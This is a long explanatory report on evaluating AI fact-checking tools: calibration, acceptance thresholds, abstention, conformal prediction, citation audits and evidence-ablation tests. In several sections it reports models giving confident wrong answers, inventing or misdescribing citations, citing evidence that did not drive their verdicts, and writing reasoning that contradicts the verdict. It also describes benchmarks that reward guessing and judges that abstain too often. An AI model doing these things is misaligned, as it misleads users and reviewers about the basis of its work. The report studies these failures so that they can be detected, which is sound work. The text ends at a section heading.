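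Any such correction depends on future cases resembling the old ones. The tool that is right on 94% of routine cases and 54% of rare ones has an overall accuracy of 90% when rare cases make up a tenth of the work. If they grow to half, its accuracy drops to 74%, but the score on the screen stays at 0.90 because the tool itself has not changed. A user who looks only at the scores will see no warning.

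Khan and Misri tested this by fitting temperatures for 33 versions of Laya. With a random split of the questions, the correction helped 31 versions. When they held out a whole set of questions, such as those about hardware faults, it helped only 21. They also cite a Turkish model whose calibration error rose from 0.027 to 0.045 after temperature scaling when it was given new support questions, and a triage model whose ECE went from 0.04 to 0.40 as its cases changed over time.

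Confidence scores are especially unreliable on questions that invite a common mistake. Abbasli and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers claim by claim and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 on ordinary trivia. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the ECE was 0.412, because the model produced the misconceptions fluently and with high confidence. Fact-checkers receive many claims of this kind, so a vendor's calibration figures from general-knowledge questions may be far too optimistic.

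Dey and colleagues propose a way to adapt confidence scores to new cases before anyone has labelled them. They train an estimator on old cases, use it to predict which new answers are right, and adjust the scores to match the predictions. The method tolerates errors in the estimator as long as they cancel out among answers with the same score, but checking whether they do requires some labelled new cases.

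A newsroom that has tested a tool on 300 claims and saved the score with each verdict can fit a correction to the scores on half of the claims and check it on the rest. If 100 verdicts fall in the band around 0.9, the margin of error on their accuracy is about 6 percentage points, so the newsroom could distinguish 90% accuracy from 70%, but not from 87%. To keep the figures current, it can check a random sample of new verdicts from each band. In a simulation with 200 human labels, Choi and colleagues found that the typical error in estimating a model's overall accuracy was 2.5 points when larger bands received more of the labels and 4.6 points when every band received the same number.

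## Deciding which verdicts to accept and which to refer

Once an organisation knows how often a tool is right at each confidence score, it can decide which verdicts to use straight away and which to send to a person. The decision also depends on how serious an error would be and how much work a review would take.

### The acceptance rule

Let *p* be the probability that a verdict is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *R* the cost of a review. Accepting the verdict without review costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, so it is the cheaper choice when:

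(1 − *p*) × *C* < *R*, or *p* > 1 − *R* / *C*

If an error costs the supermarket $10,000 and a review costs $200, the threshold for accepting a verdict is 1 − 200/10,000, or 98%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such rules to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best trade-off between errors and the cost of rejecting a case.

The rule fails if *p* is not the real probability. At a stated confidence of 98.5%, the expected loss appears to be $150, so the supermarket skips the review. If the tool is right on only 83% of such verdicts, the real expected loss is $1,700 a case. Over 100 cases, the supermarket saves $20,000 on reviews but loses about $170,000 to errors.

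It can guard against this by checking past verdicts that scored above the threshold. By the rule of three, about 150 verdicts without an error would suggest a real error rate below 2%. If an error costs only $1,000, the threshold drops to 80% and about 15 verdicts without an error would be enough.

A tool's "true" and "false" verdicts may need different treatment. In the newsroom's test on 10,000 claims, about 1.2% of the "true" verdicts and half of the "false" ones were wrong. At $10,000 an error, accepting a "true" verdict costs about $122 on average and accepting a "false" one costs $5,000. The newsroom should therefore accept the "true" verdicts and review the "false" ones. If it had judged every verdict by the tool's overall accuracy of 90%, it would have reviewed them all.

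The rule also depends on reviewers catching every error. If they catch only a share *r* and add none of their own, the threshold becomes 1 − *R* / (*r* × *C*). With *r* at 50%, it falls from 98% to 96%, because reviewers catch fewer of the errors referred to them.

### Answering some cases and referring the rest

Selective prediction means that a tool answers the cases in which its confidence reaches a cutoff and refers the others. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies the method to scientific claims, measures the results with two figures. If *n* of *N* verdicts reach the cutoff and *w* of those are wrong:

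coverage = *n* / *N*

selective risk = *w* / *n*

Each cutoff gives one point on a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. If the confidence scores are informative, the error rate falls as the tool answers fewer cases. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) notes that both figures are necessary. A tool could make no errors if it answered only the easiest claim in a hundred.

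The table shows an invented example with 1,000 verdicts and the supermarket's costs.

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Wrong verdicts accepted | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None accepted | 0% | 0 | $200,000 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2 (0.4%) | $120,000 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 12 (1.7%) | $180,000 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 32 (3.8%) | $350,000 |
| All accepted | 100% | 62 (6.2%) | $620,000 |

A cutoff of 0.90 costs $60,000 more than a cutoff of 0.95. It accepts 200 more verdicts, and ten of them (5%) are wrong. The overall error rate is still 1.7%, below the 2% limit, because higher-scoring verdicts are wrong less often. The acceptance rule therefore has to apply to each band of scores separately.

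How much abstaining helps depends on how well a tool's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for a small model, Qwen-7B, on science questions, one based on token probabilities and the other on the model's check of its own answer. When the model answered 80% of the questions, the error rate was 36.9% using token probabilities and 27.1% using the self-check. For a user who could tolerate 10% errors, the self-check raised the share of questions the model could answer from 0.9% to 46.3%. On questions about common misconceptions, the self-check helped less, reducing the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5% when the model answered 80% of them.

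Abstaining can also reduce one kind of error but not the other. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested citation checkers, including bibtex-updater, which was developed alongside the benchmark. With the 12% to 14% of entries that this tool could not verify left out, its false alarms stayed at about 5% of real citations. But the share of invented citations it caught rose from 82.0% to 99.2% among the entries it ruled on. That helps a lawyer who fears missing an invented citation, provided someone checks the entries left out.

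### Two methods from 2026

Yang's July 2026 test on 95 claims (57 true and 38 false) also included a selective fact-checker, an agent built on GPT-5.4 that could search the web and academic papers, run code, and return "uncertain". Yang compared it with the same model in simpler set-ups that had to answer every claim.

| Set-up | Right | Wrong | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92 | 3 | 0 |
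| Model with web search | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Selective agent | 87 | 2 | 6 |

The agent was right on 97.8% of the claims it answered. But the model with ordinary web search answered every claim and made the same number of errors, so the agent's abstentions did not reduce errors. The web-search model must also have been right on at least four of the six claims the agent referred. At the supermarket's prices, the six extra reviews would add $1,200 to the cost of using the agent.

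Yang interprets the abstentions as caution about weak evidence, since five of the six were on claims that rested on web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the other claims. The test also shows little about abstention because there were so few errors to avoid.

A method from January 2026, in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, sends uncertain claims to a search instead of a person. It measures certainty mainly by the difference between the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". To measure consistency, it has the model explain the claim twice, once assuming that it is true and once assuming that it is false, and another model scores how far the explanations contradict each other. A model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra should name Canberra in both. The two measures give four routes:

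| | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | Answer from memory | Search for the points in conflict |
| **Low certainty** | Identify the missing information and search for it | Search in several rounds |

The researchers compared this with FIRE, an earlier method that uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to search. On HoVER, a dataset of claims that need several pieces of evidence, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.76 for false claims and from 0.39 to 0.52 for true ones. On SciFact the gains were only 0.03 to 0.04, and on HoVER's false claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than it had with FIRE.

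The combined score was still too poorly calibrated for a threshold of 98%. For GPT-4o-mini on HoVER, its expected calibration error was 21 percentage points, compared with 39 for stated confidence. According to the paper's text, the longer search works best on all three datasets when certainty is low and the explanations agree, but its table shows the targeted search working best on two of them.

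The route without a search is probably the riskiest, because a model's answer can score high on both certainty and consistency even when it relies on an outdated fact. An organisation could use the same two measures to choose cases for human review, but the study did not test that.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a tool's scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A newsroom could set it up as follows:

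1. It takes 99 claims with known answers that played no part in training the tool.
2. For each claim, it subtracts the probability the tool gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means the tool did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new claim, it keeps every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

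If the tool gives "refuted" 0.87, "not enough information" 0.10 and "supported" 0.03 for the Brackwell claim, only "refuted" remains. If the probabilities were 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, two labels would remain and the newsroom could refer the claim to a reviewer.

With *n* calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of *α*, the threshold is the result at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the guarantee:

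1 − *α* ≤ P(the set contains the right label) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

For the newsroom, the probability is between 90% and 91%. The lower limit holds even for a poor model, but its sets will contain more labels. A 98% target needs at least 49 calibration cases, because with fewer the set has to include every label.

The same idea can filter the statements in a long answer. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the software scores each statement's uncertainty and removes statements that score above a threshold. With a 90% target, all the remaining statements should be correct in at least 90% of answers. For Brackwell, the filter might keep the founding year and the recall but remove the disputed cause, which is the part the supermarket needs.

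The guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new claims get a single label and the other 400 get two or three. About 100 of the 1,000 label sets will miss the right label. If all the misses are among the single labels, about 17% of the verdicts the newsroom accepts without review will be wrong, even though the method has met its 90% target.

As with calibration, a good average can also hide poor results for some groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports better reliability for subgroups when the threshold varies with each case's features. Small groups remain difficult. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), coverage within groups was close to the target on average over 100 runs but varied widely from run to run. Merging similar groups made coverage steadier but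 moved it away from the target.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases and that the tool handles them the same way. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models were shown unanimous wrong answers from other models, although the questions had not changed. A newsroom that calibrated its tool on health claims should not expect 90% coverage during an election campaign. It would need to recalibrate with recent election claims.

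### Why models answer when they should abstain

Some tools, including Yang's agent, let the model decide when to abstain, and models often answer when they should not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models learn to guess because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up details.

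Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the test's instructions and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. The supermarket's target of 98% gives a penalty of 49 points, which matches its costs. Accepting a right verdict saves the $200 review, while accepting a wrong one costs $9,800 more than a review would have, which is 49 times the saving.

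OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. But even the more cautious model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

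Test scores are probably not the only cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Changing the rewards in training seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

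Models can also abstain too often. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work in which large models tended to answer wrongly when the supplied text was insufficient. In their own test, however, the larger judges abstained far too often on claims with complete evidence. A buyer should therefore test a tool on claims with sufficient evidence in its sources and on claims without it.

### NewsGuard's audits and NPR's test

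NewsGuard, an American company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, regularly tests how leading chatbots respond to false claims in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to answer more often but to rely on unreliable sites.

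Correct answers also became more common, rising from 51% to 65%. But the error rate among the answers the chatbots gave rose from 26% to 35%, so answering more often at the old accuracy would not account for all the extra errors. One possible explanation is that the chatbots had previously declined the hardest prompts.

Each audit uses only about ten false claims, so a single difficult claim can shift the result considerably. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) counted false information in 94 of 330 responses, or 28%. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a rate of 20% for July, and the rate rose to 35% in August. That one-month rise is almost as large as the rise over the whole year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses in January 2026. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its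 public summary gives no overall rate.

The prompts are also deliberately adversarial. NewsGuard presents each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as a reflection of how people use chatbots. But writing propaganda on request and misleading a reporter are different failures, and the combined rate doesn't separate them. Because every claim is false, a chatbot that rejected everything would also get a perfect score.

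The American public broadcaster NPR got better results in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots in mid-July. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, and Google objected that many of these provided useful context and links.

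The result does not show that chatbots had improved since NewsGuard's audits. NPR left out the prompts from people trying to spread a claim, and some of its narratives had been circulating since December, which gave fact-checkers more time to publish corrections. The chatbots NewsGuard tested had also debunked 75% of false claims in July 2025, a month before they did much worse.

One of the muddled answers shows why a caveat is a poor substitute for abstaining. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The caveat, that there was no official confirmation, came only in the sixth paragraph. A tool that cannot confirm a claim should put that in the verdict, where the user will see it first.

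### The cost of abstaining

The cost of a referral includes the delay as well as the reviewer's time. If a review costs $200 and the two-day wait for it costs another $300, *R* is $500 and the supermarket's threshold falls from 98% to 95%. When a patient may have sepsis, waiting a few hours for a review could do more harm than a false alarm.

Referrals can also exceed what reviewers can handle. Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 claims a day and refers half of them. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. With ten reviewers, the backlog would grow by 260 claims a day. The organisation would do best to start with the cases with the highest expected loss, (1 − *p*) × *C*, which are not always those with the lowest confidence. A verdict with a confidence of 0.97 whose failure would cost $50,000 has an expected loss of $1,500, compared with $200 for one at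 0.80 whose failure would cost $1,000.

Someone also has to decide what happens while a case awaits review. If a benefits office pays claimants during the review, it risks paying fraudulent claims. If it withholds the money, honest claimants go without it because the tool was uncertain. That uncertainty can affect some groups more than others. In the test by Qazi and colleagues, most of the larger models gave definite verdicts less often on claims about the Global South.

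Many chatbot users have no reviewer to turn to, so the value of a refusal depends on what they do next. NewsGuard reported that false answers rose by 17 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while refusals fell by 31 points. On those numbers, the change was worthwhile only if a false answer is less than about 1.8 times as harmful as a refusal.

In NPR's test, ordinary search results left false narratives unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries that appear above search results. A chatbot that declined those questions would have sent its users to a worse source on average. Showing no summary would often have been better, and Bing no longer generates one for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft.

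## Checking the evidence record

A reviewer handling a referred case can start with the evidence record. For Brackwell, the record includes the regulator's report and a sentence quoted from it. Six questions help establish whether a record justifies the verdict, and software works much better for some of them than for others.

| Question | What software can do | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
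| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a register of cases, papers or web addresses | Tracing sources that the register lacks |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search its text for the quotation | Seeing whether the surrounding text changes the meaning |
| Does it support the whole claim? | Estimate the answer, with some errors | Comparing the passage with each part of the claim |
| Is it reliable and current? | Look for retractions, reversals and newer versions | Deciding whether it is good enough for this decision |
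| Did it drive the verdict? | Remove it and run the tool again | Deciding whether the remaining text justifies the verdict |
| What contrary evidence is missing? | Run more searches | Knowing where else such evidence would be |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, points out that a list of sources often establishes only whether the sources exist, and sometimes does not establish even that.

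### Invented court cases

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), including 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think the total is high, all things considered.

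Part of the decline could be due to cases that have not yet been added to the database. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database total at 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters may also rise. The database also covers only cases that a court noticed and wrote about.

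*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, explains which check catches which error. A citation lookup catches a case that doesn't exist. Finding out whether a real case supports the point it is cited for requires reading it carefully. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision, catches a case that a court has overturned. None of these checks catches a concession that harms the client, so a lawyer who knows the client's case has to notice it.

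The Free Law Project's lookup page is the simplest check, but it can mislead users because it handles only one citation at a time. If a user pastes in a whole paragraph, the page returns a result only for the first citation. Checking a complete brief requires the developer service that Lissner described, which now draws on more than 18 million citations.

### Real cases with false descriptions

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief that would have passed a citation lookup. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The lawyer who signed it admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The corrected version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions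 of the cases.

The cases were real, and removing the quotation marks would have left a program that matches quotations with nothing to check. The change therefore made errors in the brief harder for software to detect without making the brief more accurate. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

Tools that search legal databases also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

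### An accurate summary under the wrong label

A record can describe its source correctly and still put it in the wrong category. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) gives the example of *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. The court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted to checking too little but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from.

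The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented incidents in its tracker of AI failures. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the AI system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that do not establish the origin of false citations. Its process also includes a check by a model, which must quote the document exactly, but the label can be wrong even when the quotation is genuine.

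Newswire.nz, which produced the article that Newsroom America carried, could not find out whether a model, a fixed rule or an editor chose the label, so the case doesn't prove that a model made the mistake. The lawyer's denial also doesn't prove that no AI was used. Charlotin's database handles such cases better, because it includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI and marks them "Alleged AI Use".

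Anyone testing a classification tool should therefore score its labels separately from its summaries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that does this for another tracker by comparing a model's incident ratings with the consensus of human experts.

### Audits of cited sources

Some of the best-known audits of whether sources support the statements attached to them come from medicine. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated method that writes medical questions and scores the sources in a model's answers. It agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Models without web access gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with a search engine did not invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support.

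The published version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If these statements occurred at random, an answer with four statements would have full support only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). More than half of GPT-4o's answers had full support, so unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them. A reader who finds an unsupported statement should check the rest of that answer more closely.

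Those models are old, and invented references have since become rare in some products. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that a clinical search tool returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. But the study did not test whether the references supported the tool's statements, so a hospital can't treat the result as a measure of accuracy.

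*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested the citations in answers that three models gave to unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the citations led to real papers or trials, except those from GLM-5.1, which often invented trial numbers. A judge model then compared each real source with the statement that cited it. "Wrong paper" means that the source exists but doesn't support the statement.

| Model | Real citations | Supported | Partly supported | Wrong paper | Wrong paper, second judge |
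|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rate of wrong papers mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the citations, and the rate falls by a third with a different judge. With either judge, partial support is much more common than a wrong paper. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, counts a source as partial support if it supports only one component of a claim. For example, the recall notice only partly supports a sentence about Brackwell's recall and its cause.

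A cited paper may even contradict the statement it is cited for. *MagTrace* (2026), which covers research on magnetic materials, compared citations with the papers' abstracts. The abstract contradicted the claim for 21 of 122 citations (17%) when a model worked from memory, 65 of 1,274 (5%) with a single search, and 36 of 550 (7%) for an agent that could search repeatedly. All these papers exist, so a check for existence would have accepted them.

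A citation can be real but come from an unrelated field. *BizSage* (2026) audited twenty literature surveys from each of several AI research systems. About 40% of the real citations from one of them, InternAgent-1.5, were to papers in unrelated fields. The paper's own system had no invented references among 894, but this part of the audit checked only whether a cited paper was on topic, a much lower standard than whether it supported a particular sentence.

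Software can help with the harder check too. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined 38 claims by AI systems that a paper closely matched a proposed research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked their own claims in a separate step, they rejected 21 of those 26, but also three of the 12 correct ones.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports even better results from a test in which errors were planted in a paper, such as citing work on one statistical technique in a sentence about another. Its citation auditor caught every planted miscitation in three repetitions and flagged none of the unaltered citations. But planted errors may be easier to catch than those a model makes naturally, so a person should still read the source for any statement on which a decision depends.

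Checking an evidence record is quicker if each statement has its own link to a source passage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a medical system that provides such links, and cites a trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations in this format much more. But this higher trust helps only if the links are correct.

### Whether a source is good enough

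Even a source that fully supports a claim may be inadequate for the decision. For example, a drug trial in adults can support a statement about a dose but be a poor basis for treating a child. The checks listed in *When fluency outpaces provenance* include the study's design, population and age, and the authority of the institution behind it.

Software can check whether a source has been retracted or replaced, but it can miss cases because of the gaps that Shah and colleagues found in registers. In law, Hicks reports a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Commercial citators catch these but require a subscription. The Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer experts helped to prepare.

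### Evidence cited and evidence used

A tool can cite a source that played no part in its verdict. The Brackwell judge might return "refuted" because its training data included an article about the recall, and then cite the regulator's report. The report supports the verdict, so a reader who opens it will find nothing wrong. But the tool might have returned the same verdict if the report had blamed salmonella, and it could fail on a later recall that its training data doesn't cover.

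Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by removing evidence:

1. The model receives a claim and a set of sentences, and returns a verdict and the sentences it relied on.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this until they have removed evidence four times.

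A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. If *a*₀ is its accuracy at the start and *a*ᵣ its accuracy after *r* removals, the share of accuracy it keeps is:

*g*ᵣ = *a*ᵣ / *a*₀

A low share is good in this test, because the test still counts the original label as correct after the evidence for it is gone. The table gives the results on FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia.

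| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Share kept after one removal | Share kept after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary extra training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to abstain without evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

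The two specially trained versions of Llama have almost the same accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. But one nearly always withdrew its verdict when its evidence was removed, while the other rarely did. On three other datasets, about science, climate and COVID-19, the version with ordinary training kept 90% to 96% of its accuracy after the first removal of evidence.

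Deng and colleagues attribute the persistent verdicts to knowledge from training. As the evidence disappeared, the original Llama model's internal activity also moved towards its pattern for answering from memory, although the change was small on the science claims. But the researchers acknowledge that the remaining sentences may still have supported the claim, since datasets seldom mark every relevant sentence. They also left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the ordinary training gave Llama no examples of when to abstain, and it may have learned to rule for or against every claim.

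The version that abstains was trained on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the right label, and once without the evidence and labelled "not enough information". This training lowered accuracy on climate claims with all the evidence provided, from 84.5% with ordinary training to 74.9%. Some of that difference may come from correct answers that the ordinarily trained version gave without good evidence.

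A buyer can run one round of this test by hand. If the buyer removes the regulator's report from the Brackwell packet, the only remaining evidence about the cause is the newspaper's mention of suspected salmonella, so the verdict should change to "not enough information". If it stays "refuted", the report was not necessary for the verdict. If two good sources contain the same information, the buyer has to remove both, because either one alone could reasonably support the verdict.

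### Written reasoning

The prose justification on a results page may also have little to do with the verdict. A language model generates text in order, so reasons written after the verdict cannot have caused it. Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, because they become part of the model's input, but they don't necessarily do so. In the Labor Day example from Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge's reasoning concluded "refuted", but it then entered "supported" as the verdict.

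In August 2026, Ghafoor and colleagues compared models' reasoning with that of expert reviewers on the 84 false claims that misrepresent real studies. They divided each explanation into the study's context, its findings, the mismatch with the claim and the type of fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. When given the full study, GPT-5 reached the right verdict with reasoning that matched the experts' on 32.1% of the claims, compared with 15.5% for the open model Qwen3-32B and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

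A model's reasoning can differ from the experts' and still be sound, so the researchers checked whether the differing lines of reasoning were true to the study, relevant and sufficient for the verdict. Depending on the model, 80% to 87% of all lines of reasoning were acceptable, including those that matched the experts'. The remaining 13% to 20% were flawed even though they accompanied a correct verdict. These figures are rough because a single researcher, who knew which model had written each explanation, made the final decisions about whether it was true to the study. When that researcher reviewed them a second time, the share of Qwen's lines of reasoning that differed from the experts' but were true to the study rose from 50% to 81%.

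The models also caught more of the false claims without the study. GPT-5 labelled 84.9% of them incorrect from memory and 74.6% with the full text, while Opus 4.7 fell from 76.6% to 44.6%. This may be because the models had seen published reviews of these claims in training. They may also tend to reject unusual health claims, which would help on a test with no true ones. The full study contains the findings that the claim distorts, and a model can mistake these for support. Whatever the cause, an explanation that discusses the study in detail doesn't show that the model needed the study to reach its verdict.

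Readers should treat a tool's written reasoning as an argument to check against the sources. A sound argument can justify a verdict even if the tool reached that verdict in another way, but it gives little assurance that the tool's next verdict will be correct.

### Logs, hashes and signatures

Logs record the steps a tool took, such as its searches, the pages it retrieved and the model version that read them. They can show whether a particular document, such as a regulator's report, was in the evidence the tool had on the day of its verdict. Logs are most useful with a saved copy of each page, because a web page may change or disappear before someone appeals the verdict.

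A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Altering even one character produces a different code, so changes to a saved file can be detected. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file, and a timestamp from an independent service shows that the file existed by a certain time. Together, they can prove that the tool's operator had signed a given copy of the regulator's report by 9:14 on 3 June and that nobody has changed the copy since. They can't prove that the samples tested negative for salmonella or that the report was enough to refute the claim. An operator can also sign a log that leaves out a search or contains a false entry.

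In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used several of these methods when they tested their own fact-checking engine. They published a hash of the test data so that others could confirm they used the standard set of 29,320 claims. Before they ran the first claim, they also recorded their rules for stopping the test in a version-control system, which keeps a history of changes. These steps make it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards. But the hash can't be used to check whether the human labels are right, and because the engine's code is closed, outsiders have to trust the company about which version ran.

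### The case for an auditable checker

Most automated checkers return one model's judgment with little explanation. GauntletScore instead splits a claim into parts and puts closed questions about each part to models from different companies. It stores every answer with its source in a ledger, and a fixed formula combines the answers into a verdict. A reviewer can then find the answer that decided the verdict and the passage it was based on. Hobbs and Hinson argue that being able to trace a verdict this way matters more as courts begin to demand verification. In September 2026, for example, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

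Keeping such a record did not reduce accuracy. Each claim in the test came with a document, and the engine had to decide whether the document supported it. The engine was scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it caught. It scored 79.51%, effectively tied with the best published single model at 79.45%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the whole engine scored 80.00% and one of its component models scored 79.63% alone, a difference that could also be due to chance. The reason to choose the engine is therefore its records, since the test shows no clear gain in accuracy over the best single models.

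The ledger did help its builders examine their own rules. One rule, which compares numbers in the claim with those in the document, had wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Because the test had far more supported claims, the rule rejected about 0.47% of them and caught about 0.45% of the unsupported ones, so its harm and benefit roughly balanced across the whole test. The builders could not have worked this out if the tool had stored only final verdicts.

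Hobbs and Hinson founded and hold shares in Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore. They released the engine's verdict on every claim and a scoring program, so others can check the score, but nobody else can rerun the engine. Its code, instructions and the names of its component models remain secret, which limits what an outside auditor could examine. For the test, they also switched off the engine's web search and its methods for weighing several sources, so the results do not show how well the product finds evidence or handles conflicts between sources. Customers normally receive a report with the sources and passages behind each verdict. The test used none of these reports, so it did not measure whether they help reviewers catch more of the tool's mistakes.

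## Asking a second model

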